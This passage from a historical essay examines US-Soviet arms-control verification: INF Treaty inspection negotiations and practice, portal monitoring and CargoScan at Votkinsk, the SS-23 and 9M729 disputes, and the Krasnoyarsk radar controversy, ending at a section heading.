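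Coe and Vaynman conclude that some of the Soviet proposals were probably bluffs. Moscow could offer free access to its factories at little risk if it expected Washington to refuse, much as American negotiators had offered inspections in earlier decades expecting a Soviet refusal. Other evidence suggests that the change was genuine. The papers of Vitaly Kataev, a Central Committee official who worked on arms control, show that Soviet officials were privately considering inspections of missile plants before Reykjavik. By then, several Soviet agencies had concluded that the old fears of inspectors were exaggerated. In a private meeting in December 1987, Akhromeyev offered to let Americans count the bombs on Soviet bombers under a future strategic treaty if Soviet inspectors could do the same on American bombers, but the American negotiator Paul Nitze refused.

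Soviet leaders were probably ready to open particular bases and factories. It is unknown whether they would have opened any site that an American inspector named, because Washington dropped the idea before they had to answer.

### Why Washington retreated

American officials began to take the inspections more seriously once a treaty looked possible. Any inspection rights they won in the Soviet Union would also apply in the United States, where Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, advanced radar and industrial processes in military plants. The CIA recommended against any on-site inspections, according to an October 1987 press account that Coe and Vaynman cite. Critics of "anytime, anywhere" inspections called the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it might entitle Soviet inspectors to visit a breakfast cereal factory.

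Parts of the American government had objected to such proposals before. In 1984, during preparations for talks on chemical weapons, the Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted unimpeded access to all military and government-owned facilities. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department and the intelligence agencies opposed this, arguing that the United States should not propose terms it could not accept.

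On 22 July 1987 Gorbachev gave up the remaining 100 warheads and agreed to eliminate all INF missiles, including those in Asia. The United States then re-examined its demand for suspect-site inspections. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency records that officials weighed the benefits of these inspections against Soviet access to sensitive facilities and private property, and decided to accept less than they had demanded.

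Verification was also the first item when Reagan met his advisers in a Miami hotel on 10 September, four days before the United States presented its revised treaty. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* describes the advisers arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. She believes this doubt helped produce the treaty. If Washington had been certain that Moscow would cheat, an agreement would have been pointless, and if it had been certain that Moscow would comply, it would have had less reason to accept the burdens of inspection.

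The complete ban explains part of the retreat, because any SS-20 found in the open would prove a violation. But the ban did not help inspectors find a missile in an undeclared warehouse, which was the purpose of suspect-site visits. Protecting American secrets must have counted for a lot. Major General William Burns, who directed the arms control agency in 1988, told Congress that "anywhere, anytime" inspections would unnecessarily put American security interests at risk.

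### The problem at Votkinsk

The hardest site to agree on was a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty would not restrict. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in closed canisters. An inspector who opened every canister could catch a banned SS-20, but would also learn a great deal about a new Soviet strategic weapon. The United States would not have accepted such inspections at its own plants either.

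After the two sides agreed to ban all production and flight-testing of INF missiles, American negotiators thought for a few months that they could do without permanent monitoring at factories. In October, however, the Soviet side stated that the first stages of the SS-20 and SS-25 were "outwardly similar, though not interchangeable". If the plant could secretly make SS-20 stages while producing the SS-25, a ban on the SS-20 would be difficult to check.

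The solution was portal monitoring, in which resident inspectors continuously watch what leaves a factory gate. Sources differ on who asked for it. American officials told the press in November that they had insisted on inspecting Votkinsk, but the official history credits Moscow with proposing it in October, reviving an idea that was originally American. In return, Soviet inspectors would watch the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, which had made stages for the Pershing II and now made them for other missiles. Each side could station 30 inspectors at the other's plant, scan every missile canister that left, and open eight a year.

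The similarity of the missiles also caused a problem at SS-25 bases, where a crew might keep an SS-20 in a garage. Moscow agreed to open the garage roofs and move the missiles outside up to six times a year, at short notice, so that American satellites could photograph them.

### The last disputes and the final terms

Much of the Soviet resistance in the autumn was about procedure. Soviet negotiators wanted enough notice to arrange transport and prepare a site, while the Americans wanted to arrive before anyone could move a missile. The two sides also began with different ideas of an inspector's job, as the table shows.

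| Subject | American proposal in 1987 | Early Soviet position | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect sites | Short-notice visits, dropped after July | None in the April draft | No visits |
| Missile factories | Continuous monitoring | Access inside | Resident inspectors at the gates of one plant on each side |
| Notice | A few hours | Time to prepare | Inspectors name the site after they land |
| Search of a site | Any structure or container that could hide a missile | Count the missiles that the host presents | Everything within the site large enough to hold a banned missile, stage or launcher |
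| Initial data | Inspections to check it | None in the April draft | Inspections within 90 days of entry into force |

Moscow was also slow to provide its data. It put off work on the exchange for months, then delivered the figures in four instalments between 26 October and 2 December, six days before the signing.

In November the highest officials on both sides were still arguing about verification. One of the most contentious issues was whether the United States could keep some of its own sites off the inspection list. The two sides settled the last points in Geneva on 24 November. In the final minutes of the session, the Soviet side accepted an American offer to open a ballistic missile plant and a San Diego factory that made cruise missile launchers, in exchange for access to comparable Soviet plants. "They thought we were just bluffing," a senior American official said in the Los Angeles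 Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* (1987). Soviet negotiators had apparently expected Washington to drop its demands rather than admit Soviet inspectors.

The usual account is largely right about procedure, since the United States wrote most of the rules and the Soviet Union accepted them after resisting. It is misleading about the scope of access, because the United States voluntarily gave up suspect-site visits and did not take up the Soviet offer to let inspectors inside factories. Soviet inspectors also gained access to American missile bases in five NATO countries, and those governments had to approve this access separately.

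Under the treaty, inspectors could not visit undeclared sites or enter the production areas of the factories they monitored, and they did not oversee the destruction of nuclear warheads. Each side could remove the warhead device and guidance system before destroying a missile, in part because American officials thought it would be very difficult to verify that a warhead no longer existed.

Negotiators understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some missiles, but the ban on flight tests would make a secret force harder to keep reliable. The United States at first opposed a Soviet plan to destroy missiles by launching them, because the launches might yield useful test data. The compromise allowed up to 100 such launches in the first six months and barred the transmission of flight measurements except for safety.

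### Secrecy inside the Soviet government

The Soviet leadership made these concessions in a very closed way. The most disputed one concerned the Oka, a new missile known in the West as the SS-23. Soviet forces had tested it only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's minimum of 500, but Shevardnadze and Gorbachev agreed to include it during the Moscow talks of 13 and 14 April 1987. Akhromeyev, who opposed this, was not in the room. Savranskaya and Blanton write that Gorbachev invited him in only when the discussion moved on to strategic weapons, and that press coverage the next day gave the impression that he had attended throughout.

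Gorbachev reported on the talks to the Politburo on 16 April but did not mention the concession until 9 July. In late May a West German amateur pilot, Mathias Rust, flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed in central Moscow. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov, who called the decision a "state crime", with a more loyal minister. Officers who kept objecting to the loss of the Oka faced threats of party discipline.

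The habit of secrecy also affected the data exchange. On 16 October a high-level Soviet committee on arms control met to discuss what to tell the Americans about the Oka. Its background paper stated that a modified version could fly up to 600 kilometres, and recommended concealing this and declaring a range of 400. The drafters also saw an opportunity to bring a planned American missile, the Lance-2, under the treaty by lowering its minimum range to 400 kilometres to fit the Oka, but the minimum stayed at 500.

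## What INF inspectors did and what they found

The INF Treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988, and the first American inspectors landed in Moscow a month later. Neither government had much experience of this work. The 35 states of the Stockholm agreement carried out only five inspections between them in 1987, whereas the INF Treaty allowed the two countries more than 340 in its first year. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official American history by Harahan, reports that planners in Washington expected to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. The Pentagon set up the On-Site Inspection Agency to do the job.

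The Soviet Union gave most of its inspection work to the Defence Ministry, although senior officers had opposed inspection in 1986. A new office in the ministry, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centre, handled the treaty's official messages, sent inspectors abroad and escorted American inspectors at Soviet missile bases. Its head, General Vladimir Medvedev, described his inspectors as mainly senior missile officers with long service.

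### The declarations

Baseline inspectors worked from data the two governments exchanged on 1 June. Each government supplied an updated list of its missiles, launchers and support equipment at every site, with map coordinates, site diagrams, photographs, and the dimensions and weight of each type of missile. The United States declared 846 missiles and 289 launchers at 31 sites. The Soviet Union declared 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers at 130 sites, some of them in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Each side had to update its figures twice a year and announce in advance when it would move missiles to a destruction site.

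The Soviet Union declared more SS-20 launchers than earlier Western estimates had suggested, but far fewer missiles. It declared 654 missiles and about 500 launchers. In 1987 Dewey had cited an American estimate of 440 launchers, and estimates of one to five spare missiles for each. Even one spare per launcher would have meant 880 missiles. The two launcher counts may not have covered quite the same vehicles.

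Moscow declared more launchers than the other side had found, which is some evidence of honesty, since a government hiding weapons would be unlikely to do so. The missile figure is harder to interpret. The estimates of spares may have been guesses that were too high, or the Soviet Union may have kept some missiles back. Inspectors could not settle this by counting what Moscow had declared.

### Types of inspection

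The treaty provided for five types of inspection.

| Type | Timing and quota | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 July to 29 August 1988 | Check the declared numbers and technical data |
| Elimination | Until the last missile was gone, in May 1991 | Watch the destruction of missiles and launchers |
| Close-out | After a site gave up its INF role | Confirm that no INF missiles or related activity remained |
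| Short-notice | 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five, 10 a year for the last five | Check current and former INF sites, except missile production plants |
| Portal monitoring | From July 1988, for up to 13 years | Watch what left one plant in each country |

The short-notice quotas allowed each side 185 inspections over thirteen years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' online copy of Harahan's history.

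### The inspection at Rechitsa

The first American inspection, at an SS-20 base in Byelorussia, shows how the procedure worked. Sixteen hours before the team was due to arrive, the American risk reduction centre sent its Soviet counterpart the names of the inspectors and aircrew. The message also gave the time when the team leader would name a site, but not the site itself.

Colonel Lawrence Kelley of the Marine Corps landed in Moscow with his team on the morning of 1 July. Soviet escorts under Colonel Ivan Abrosimov met them and stayed with them throughout the visit. After the minimum four-hour wait, Kelley announced he wanted to inspect the base at Rechitsa. The Soviet side then had nine hours to get him there.

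The team flew to Byelorussia and went on by bus. The base commander briefed them for about an hour, using a diagram that showed where the missiles, launchers and support equipment were, and how many of each he had. The inspection began at 4:01 in the morning. The Americans could stay for 24 hours, but Kelley declared the inspection complete after about eight.

He wrote the report in English and Russian. It had to be factual, recording the site, the type of inspection, and the numbers of missiles, stages, launchers and support equipment. Kelley and Abrosimov signed two copies, one for each government, and both teams returned to Moscow the same day. The report did not judge Soviet compliance, which was a matter for political leaders in Washington, who also had satellite evidence.

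Inspectors needed reliable measurements to tell one missile from another. An American team went to six Soviet destruction sites, where it measured and weighed a randomly chosen missile, launcher and piece of equipment of each type. A Soviet team did the same with American weapons. The two governments later set tolerances in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, signed in December 1989. A measurement could differ from the declared figure by up to three percent. Inspectors could treat a container or building as big enough to hide a missile if each of its dimensions was at least 99 percent of the missile's.

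### Results of the count

In sixty days American teams carried out 114 baseline inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, 79 of them missile operating bases. Soviet teams carried out 31. The On-Site Inspection Agency's later summary, *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), gives slightly higher figures of 117 American and 34 Soviet inspections.

Together the inspectors counted 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items. The two declarations add up to 7,771, which is 90 more than they counted, or about one percent. The reason is unclear, but Soviet crews began destroying missiles on 22 July, while the baseline inspections were still under way, which may explain some of the difference.

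Inspectors found their hosts more helpful than they had expected. Lieutenant Tamara McKenna, a Coast Guard linguist who went on 34 inspections, told Harahan that she was surprised how far the Soviets went to show the Americans everything. Soviet officials were also quick to claim success. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that Vyacheslav Lebedev, a Soviet inspector, said on landing at Greenham Common in England that both countries were strictly keeping the treaty, before his team had started counting the cruise missiles there. This goodwill made the work easier, but it was weak evidence of compliance, because a government hiding something elsewhere would also have wanted the visits to declared bases to go well.

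### Destroying the missiles

Crews launched, burned, blew up or cut apart the missiles, depending on the type. Inspectors watched the launches, fires and explosions from a safe distance, through binoculars that the host country had to supply. All the declared shorter-range missiles were gone by 27 October 1989, a month before the deadline. The Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20 at Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia, on 12 May 1991, less than three weeks before the final deadline.

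| Soviet missiles | Destroyed | American missiles | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-12 | 718 | Ground-launched cruise missile | 443 |
| SS-20 | 654 | Pershing II | 234 |
| SS-23 | 239 | Pershing IA | 169 |
| SS-4 | 149 | | |
| SSC-X-4 | 80 | | |
| SS-5 | 6 | | |
| **Total** | **1,846** | **Total** | **846** |

The Soviet Union eliminated exactly 1,000 more missiles than the United States. The totals match the declarations of June 1988, which is strong evidence that the Soviet Union destroyed the missiles it had declared, but does not show that it had declared every missile.

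After the missiles had been removed from a base, inspectors returned for a close-out visit. As the last 17 SS-12s were leaving the base at Novosysoyevka, its commander showed a reporter from the Soviet newspaper *Izvestiya* through the missile buildings and told him that the Americans would find no missiles there. The Federation of American Scientists' *Routine Closeout Inspections* records that an American team later spent 24 hours checking. At this base, at least, the treaty allowed Soviet newspaper readers, as well as foreign officers, to learn what was inside.

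Short-notice visits continued after the missiles were gone. By June 1994, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency, each side had carried out 105 of them. That was every visit the treaty allowed them in its first six years. The breakup of the Soviet Union during those years did not interrupt the inspections, and the two sides added points of entry in Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan.

The visits may have been useful for more than verifying the treaty. The Soviet Union had converted some SS-20 bases for the SS-25, a missile the treaty did not cover. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspection Team Composition and Equipment* notes that inspectors might find these bases especially interesting. Looking at them was a mild form of the espionage Khrushchev had feared, but by this time Moscow tolerated it.

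### Portal monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna

On 2 July 1988, 24 American inspectors arrived at the missile plant in Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people, and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah. Both teams watched the gates day and night and patrolled the outer fence.

The Americans at Votkinsk worked twelve-hour shifts in a small metal building. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who joined them in 1991, wrote that thirty people lived on about two and a half acres. They had to ask for permission to leave a day ahead and often didn't get it, and they always went out under escort. The Soviet inspectors in Utah lived in a suburban apartment complex about eight miles from the plant.

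The rules at both plants depended on the size of the vehicle or its cargo. At Votkinsk, inspectors were interested in railcars at least 14 metres long and trucks with cargo sections of at least that length. The plant announced each such vehicle half an hour before it reached the gate, and smaller ones could continue after an automatic measurement. At Magna, the threshold was a cargo 3.25 metres long and 1.02 metres across, because the plant had made single rocket stages, not whole missiles.

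Soviet inspectors at Magna could look at and measure every missile stage above that size. The Americans at Votkinsk could have eight missile canisters opened each year and had to rely on an X-ray machine called CargoScan for the other missiles.

### How CargoScan told the missiles apart

The SS-25 and the banned SS-20 were hard to tell apart from outside, but their second stages differed in length. The SS-20's was 2.87 metres and the SS-25's 3.07 metres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. An inspector who measured the second stage could identify the missile in the canister without learning much else about it.

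The *Memorandum of Agreement* set exact limits on the X-ray image. The image covered the 307-centimetre length of the SS-25's second stage, plus 25 centimetres at the end where the scan began and 7 at the other. It left out everything within 69.5 centimetres of the missile's centre line, so the inspectors saw two narrow strips, one along the top of the missile and one along the bottom, with a blank band 139 centimetres wide between them.

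A rocket stage is a cylinder whose walls curve inwards at both ends. The strips had to show the four points where these curves met the edges of the blank band, two at each end of the stage. The distance between the two ends gave the stage's length, and an SS-20 stage would have measured about 20 centimetres too short. The strips did not show the core of the rocket motor, and they left out nearly all the rest of the missile.

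To enforce these limits, Soviet staff put markers on the railcar to show where the Americans should switch the beam on and off, and could shield the prohibited parts of the missile. They also attached radiation sensors inside and outside the permitted area, and both sides read them after the scan. If the beam had strayed, the inspectors had to erase the image in front of their hosts and start again.

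Because of these protections, a railcar could usually leave without a scan if CargoScan broke down and the inspectors couldn't fix it within four hours. The canister openings partly made up for this weakness, because the plant could not know in advance which canisters the Americans would choose.

### The dispute of March 1990

CargoScan was behind schedule in June 1989, a year after the treaty took effect. Soviet engineers were still completing its buildings, and Soviet officials had not yet approved its technical documents, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty cited the delay as proof that nobody could verify Soviet compliance.

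In February 1990 the Americans declared the X-ray machine ready, but Soviet officials disagreed. They objected to the storage of images on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and the safety arrangements. Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, recalls in the memoir *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviet officials also worried about what the X-rays would do to the missile's solid fuel and what design details they might reveal.

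On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant gate. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American commander, asked to scan it, and the Soviet side refused. The two sides agreed to park the railcar in a building inside the American compound while their governments talked, and both kept watch over it for eight days. Two Washington newspaper columnists claimed that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on the technicians. Lifflander remembers that the guards carried rifles, never pointed them at anyone, and laid them on the floor while the group threw a foam football around. The plant was being fined for late delivery, and its managers told the Americans that the bill had reached $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether they would help pay it.

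On 9 March the Soviet side insisted on moving the railcar out. Peterson declared that the Soviets had denied the United States its treaty rights, and he had the canister opened. The inspectors shone flashlights along the missile, saw three stages and concluded that it was an SS-25, since the SS-20 had only two. Two more railcars left that day after being inspected manually but not scanned, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

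Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze. American and Soviet delegations then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the procedures that still allowed CargoScan to work as intended. It was in use by the end of the month.

The dispute came a year after the contested elections of March 1989. Soviet politics was by then far more open than it had been when the treaty was signed, but the fear of giving away missile designs remained. The two sides settled the dispute by changing technical procedures, and until then they could open the canister instead.

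### Undeclared sites and the SS-23s

Inspectors could still go only to listed sites, which was their biggest limitation. After the baseline inspections, General Roland Lajoie, the On-Site Inspection Agency's first director, said that his teams could return from a site more confident about it, but that this was not an "anytime/anywhere regime".

In 1990 it emerged that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23 missiles, which Soviet officers called the Oka. Moscow had transferred them to its allies without telling the American negotiators and had not included them in its declaration. It maintained that the treaty did not apply to the missiles because they belonged to the allies.

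This argument had some legal basis because, as *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains, only the United States and the Soviet Union were parties. The allied governments later chose to destroy their missiles outside the INF inspection system, and West Germany did the same with its own Pershing IAs. But the West German missiles were publicly known and had been an issue in the negotiations, whereas Moscow had kept quiet about the SS-23s. In October 1987, Soviet officials had also considered concealing the range of an Oka variant, so American suspicions of bad faith were reasonable.

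In the summer of 1988, American teams inspected Soviet bases in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. They had no right to enter the national armies' bases, so they could have inspected everything they were allowed to without seeing an SS-23. The missiles came to light as communist rule in the region was collapsing, apparently because of that political change rather than the inspections.

### The 9M729 and the end of the treaty

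INF inspections ended in 2001 because the treaty had limited them to thirteen years, but its ban on the missiles had no time limit. Some American monitoring at Votkinsk continued under START.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the ban with a new ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied the charge. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) lists information that Washington said it had given Moscow, including the Russian designation of the launcher, the names of the companies involved, the coordinates of the tests and details of Russia's attempts to disguise the programme. The United States put the missile's range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the report's 2017 edition, Russia had moved the missile to a deployment area from Kapustin Yar, where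 American inspectors had watched the destruction of the last SS-20. The United States withdrew, and the treaty lapsed in August 2019.

These dates do not establish that the end of inspections led Russia to cheat, or that inspections had kept Moscow compliant before 2001. The order of events is consistent with the first claim, but thirteen years passed between the last inspection and the accusation, and Russia's politics and military interests changed a great deal in that time.

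The old inspections also probably would not have caught the 9M729. They were designed to find known types of missile at listed sites. Kapustin Yar had been on the list, so a short-notice team might conceivably have come across the new launcher there. But the dispute was about how far the missile could fly, which inspectors could not have determined by measuring and weighing it. Washington based its case on its own intelligence, including evidence of the flight tests.

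Continued inspections might have given the two governments a better way to handle the accusation. In 1990 American inspectors could look inside a disputed canister. By 2014 the INF Treaty no longer gave them the right to examine a Russian missile, so the two governments argued over intelligence that the American public could see only in part.

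## The Krasnoyarsk radar: six years of denial, then an admission

In 1983, American satellites discovered a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Soviet Union denied for six years that the radar violated the ABM Treaty, until its foreign minister admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament in October 1989.

### The treaty's rule on radars

Article VI(b) of the 1972 ABM Treaty barred each country from deploying new early-warning radars "except at locations along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward".

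Both countries wanted early warning of a missile attack, but the radars that provided it could also help defend against one. Large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can track many objects at once, may be able to handle both early warning and battle management, which means following the warheads closely enough to direct interceptor missiles towards them. A radar on the border that faces outward is little help in defending the interior, because it loses sight of the warheads once they have passed over it. A radar deep inland that looks across the country's own territory could follow them for longer.

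The rule was also meant to give each side time to react. Nitze and Timbie explained in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a September 1988 memorandum to Secretary of State Shultz, that both governments had recognised in 1972 that large radars were the slowest part of a missile defence to build. As long as neither side had them in its interior, each could expect years of warning before the other could build the nationwide defence the treaty prohibited.

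In a statement attached to the treaty, the two sides agreed on one important exception, which allowed large phased-array radars anywhere if their purpose was to track objects in space.

The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 760 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, according to the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret American analysis of satellite photographs. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reported that the radar pointed across 2,500 miles (about 4,000 kilometres) of Soviet territory, including intercontinental missile fields. Both its location and its direction were illegal for an early-warning radar, so Moscow could defend it only by claiming that it was for tracking satellites.

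### Why the planners chose Siberia

The Soviet early-warning network had a gap to the north-east, towards the Pacific. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, traces the Krasnoyarsk radar to a plan the Soviet government approved in September 1979. To be legal, the radar would have had to be much further north or east, at a place such as Norilsk in the Arctic, where the weather was harsh and there was nothing to support construction on that scale.

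Two Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, later described the decision in a book that Michael Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019). They wrote that after much debate, Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff decided the matter in favour of Krasnoyarsk, mainly because it was cheaper. The CIA had reached almost the same conclusion by June 1986. Its analysts found that the radar was meant to close the warning gap and that the planners had put it in the wrong place to save money and be near transport. Hoffman notes that the agency did not declassify this report until 2000.

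The violation saved money, but it was not innocent. Podvig writes that the Soviet Union hoped to avoid a conflict with the treaty by classifying the radar as a space-surveillance station, so officials evidently knew about the rule. The label was partly true, since the radar would certainly also have tracked satellites, but it was the same type as the early-warning radars at Pechora in northern Russia and Gabala in Azerbaijan.

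The military benefit was fairly small. The north-eastern gap remained after the Soviet Union gave up the radar, and Podvig does not consider it a serious problem. The only American missiles that could have exploited it were on submarines in the Pacific, and these were not capable of a strike that would disarm the Soviet Union.

### Detection in July 1983

An American satellite photographed the site in July 1983, when the transmitter building's frame was already complete and clouds hid the receiver building. Photographic analysts compared the site with similar Soviet radars and estimated that construction had begun two to two and a half years earlier. American intelligence had therefore missed the project for at least two years, even though the receiver building was to be 86 metres high. It still found the radar without Soviet help, well before the radar could operate.

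By January 1984 the analysts had also judged that the radar was for early warning, because its antennas leaned back at 20 degrees, the same angle as those of other Soviet early-warning radars. The battle-management radars near Moscow leaned at 25 degrees, and older Soviet satellite-tracking radars combined antennas at several angles, from 20 to 80 degrees, to cover the whole sky. Their conclusion contradicted the Soviet explanation but gave little support to American fears of a secret missile defence.

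Those fears dominated the public debate. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* said in 1985 that the structure could serve as the "battle manager" of a nationwide defence. In a 1988 letter to Reagan, attached to Powell's *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, twenty senators argued that the inland site sacrificed at least six minutes of warning, and that a government would accept this loss only if it wanted the radar for battle management. The senators did not consider a simpler explanation, the cost of building in the Arctic.

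CIA analysts disagreed about how well the radar suited missile defence. Robert Gates, a senior CIA official, acknowledged this in 1986, according to the press report *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*. He added that a defence depending on a few fixed radars might not be worth having, because an enemy could attack them.

Satellite photographs had established where the radar was and which way it faced. Its purpose was harder to prove, because photographs could not show how the operators would use it.

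### Kataev's note

The United States raised the issue of the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission, which the ABM Treaty had created for such disputes. Soviet officials replied that it was a space-tracking station.

On 24 December 1986 Vitaly Kataev, the Central Committee official whose papers also cover the INF talks, wrote a reference note for his superiors about a recent speech by Gates. Gates had charged, among other things, that the radar broke the treaty. In the note, published in translation by the National Security Archive, Kataev conceded that the radar "indeed contradicts the Article 6B" because its antenna faced inland, to cover a missile threat from the north-east. He added that Soviet officials had given the Americans many space-related explanations for the radar, which the Americans disputed.

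The official position did not change, even though a party official could write the truth in a secret note. In March 1987 a speaker in the Senate complained that Moscow was still rejecting the charge both publicly and in private diplomacy, according to the Congressional Record's *Introduction of Bills and Joint Resolutions* (1987). By then, glasnost had been Gorbachev's policy for about a year.

### Four hours at the site

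In September 1987 Velikhov, who had failed in February to get Americans into Sary Shagan, got permission to show a group the Krasnoyarsk radar. Three Democratic congressmen, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, went with four staff members and two scientists, one of whom was Cochran of the NRDC. They were the first Westerners on the site. In about four hours they saw several floors of the receiver building and two of the transmitter building, took about 1,000 photographs and collected samples of concrete. Hoffman writes that nobody tried to stop them.

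The visitors found the radar shoddily built and at least two years from completion. They saw no reinforced concrete walls to protect it from a nuclear blast, which they would have expected in a radar meant to direct a missile defence during a war. They announced that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987).

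This conclusion was weak, as Zimmerman, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk*. He accepted the group's observations that the radar was an empty shell with no antennas or electronics, and that there were signs someone had removed equipment. The visitors had reasoned that an unfinished radar was not yet "deployed". Zimmerman replied that the American government defined deploying as placing something at a particular location, and that the treaty counted facilities under construction. His second point is weaker, because that clause covers the components of missile defences, and early-warning radars come under a separate article. But the visitors' reading would still have defeated the purpose of the rule. If a country could legally build a radar inland until the day it switched it on, the other side would have lost its years of warning.

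Photographs from the visit weakened the charge that Moscow was building a battle-management station. Anyone could discuss them, while the American analysis of 1984 remained secret. The visit did not show that the radar was for early warning. The Soviet hosts had opened a secret site to their guests, but they still repeated the false claim that the radar tracked satellites.

The State Department called the tour a small but welcome step and said such tours were no substitute for effective verification. This was a fair objection, since Soviet officials had chosen the guests, the date and the rooms. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*, published that month, suggested that the tour might be a way to acknowledge a mistake "without actually saying anything". It added that the few Soviet officials who discussed the radar privately called it an embarrassment.

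### The American radars at Thule and Fylingdales

Moscow responded by accusing the United States of violating the treaty too. The United States had put a new large phased-array radar into service at Thule, in Greenland, and planned another at Fylingdales, in northern England. Article VI(b) required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's own territory, but Greenland belongs to Denmark and Fylingdales is in Britain.

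Washington replied that both places had had early-warning radars before 1972 and that it was merely modernising them. The treaty's text only partly supports this argument. The rule applies to radars deployed "in the future", so the old ones were clearly legal. But the article that permits modernisation refers to missile defences and their components, and does not mention replacing an old early-warning radar with a much more capable type. Zimmerman thought the Thule radar "almost surely" violated the treaty. He noted that the planned radar at Fylingdales was near the site of the older one, but not on it.

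The Soviet complaint therefore had considerable legal merit. But the American radars undermined the rule's purpose less, because they did not scan across the United States and would have been poorly placed to direct a defence of American cities. Washington also admitted that they were for early warning.

The dispute gave Moscow something to bargain with. Zimmerman recommended giving up the Fylingdales upgrade in return for an end to the Krasnoyarsk radar, since the upgrade was not critical to American defence. The Reagan administration refused to trade a radar it considered legal for one it considered illegal.

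### Offers and refusals

Over the next two years, Moscow offered to give up more and more of the radar.

| Date | Soviet offer | American response |
|---|---|---|
| By 1987 | Each side accepts the other's disputed radars | Krasnoyarsk is illegal and must go |
| Summer 1987 | Limit the radar's electric power and allow periodic inspections | None |
| October 1987 | Stop construction for a year | Only dismantling will do |
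| August 1988 | Restrict the beam to space tracking, with American inspection; later, run the station jointly | Rejected |
| September 1988 | Turn the site into an international space research centre and destroy the transmitter antenna | Destroy both antennas and the buildings that carry them |
| September 1989 | Dismantle the radar completely, without conditions | Accepted |

The Soviet leadership was already considering demolition in 1987. On 21 November, six senior officials signed a memorandum that the National Security Archive published as *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. They included Shevardnadze and the new defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, as well as the head of the KGB. The six proposed to keep pressing for a deal involving Thule and Fylingdales. As a last resort, they proposed dismantling the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if the Soviet Union and the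 United States agreed not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. Soviet leaders valued the treaty because they believed it would prevent the United States from testing or deploying most of SDI.

The date when construction stopped is uncertain. Gorbachev told Shultz on 23 October 1987 that it would halt for one year. The following July, a White House paper cited some evidence that work had stopped, but at the end of August the American government publicly described only a "slowdown". The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* dated the halt to October 1988.

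That summer, Reagan's advisers disagreed about whether to declare the radar a "material breach", a violation serious enough to let the United States suspend some or all of the treaty. Colin Powell, the national security adviser, told Reagan that no agency had proposed suspending any of it, and critics of the declaration thought it would look weak if nothing followed. Refusing to conclude START was the more useful threat. On 31 August, the U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) said that the radar's existence made new agreements on strategic weapons or space impossible. The administration had not applied this rule to the INF Treaty, which Reagan had signed the previous December.

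A week earlier, Viktor Karpov, the head of arms control at the Soviet foreign ministry, had told Burns at a private lunch in Geneva that Moscow recognised the radar was in the wrong place. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on these talks reproduces messages that relayed Burns's account to the White House. Karpov said that Moscow might have to destroy the radar, but he had no instructions to agree to this, and a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed it. He also asked the United States not to "rub its nose in it" if the Soviet Union gave way.

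The governments spent the autumn arguing over which parts of the site had to come down. According to the State Department's record of a September meeting between Shultz and Shevardnadze, the Soviets wanted to destroy the face of the transmitter antenna but keep its building. Burns objected that this would leave the receiver and some capacity for missile defence. The Americans were willing to spare the offices and the power plant. They were also prepared to help the Soviet government save face, as Shultz said he was not afraid of giving the agreement the "positive twist" that Moscow wanted.

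In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to President George Bush that the Soviet Union would take the station down without conditions. Shevardnadze announced the decision that month at a meeting with Baker in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Gorbachev to Meet Next Year* reported that he also said Moscow would sign START without a separate agreement on space weapons. According to Krepon, Shevardnadze told Baker that Krasnoyarsk was an early-warning radar and that its builders had put it there for convenience and to save money.

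### Shevardnadze's speech

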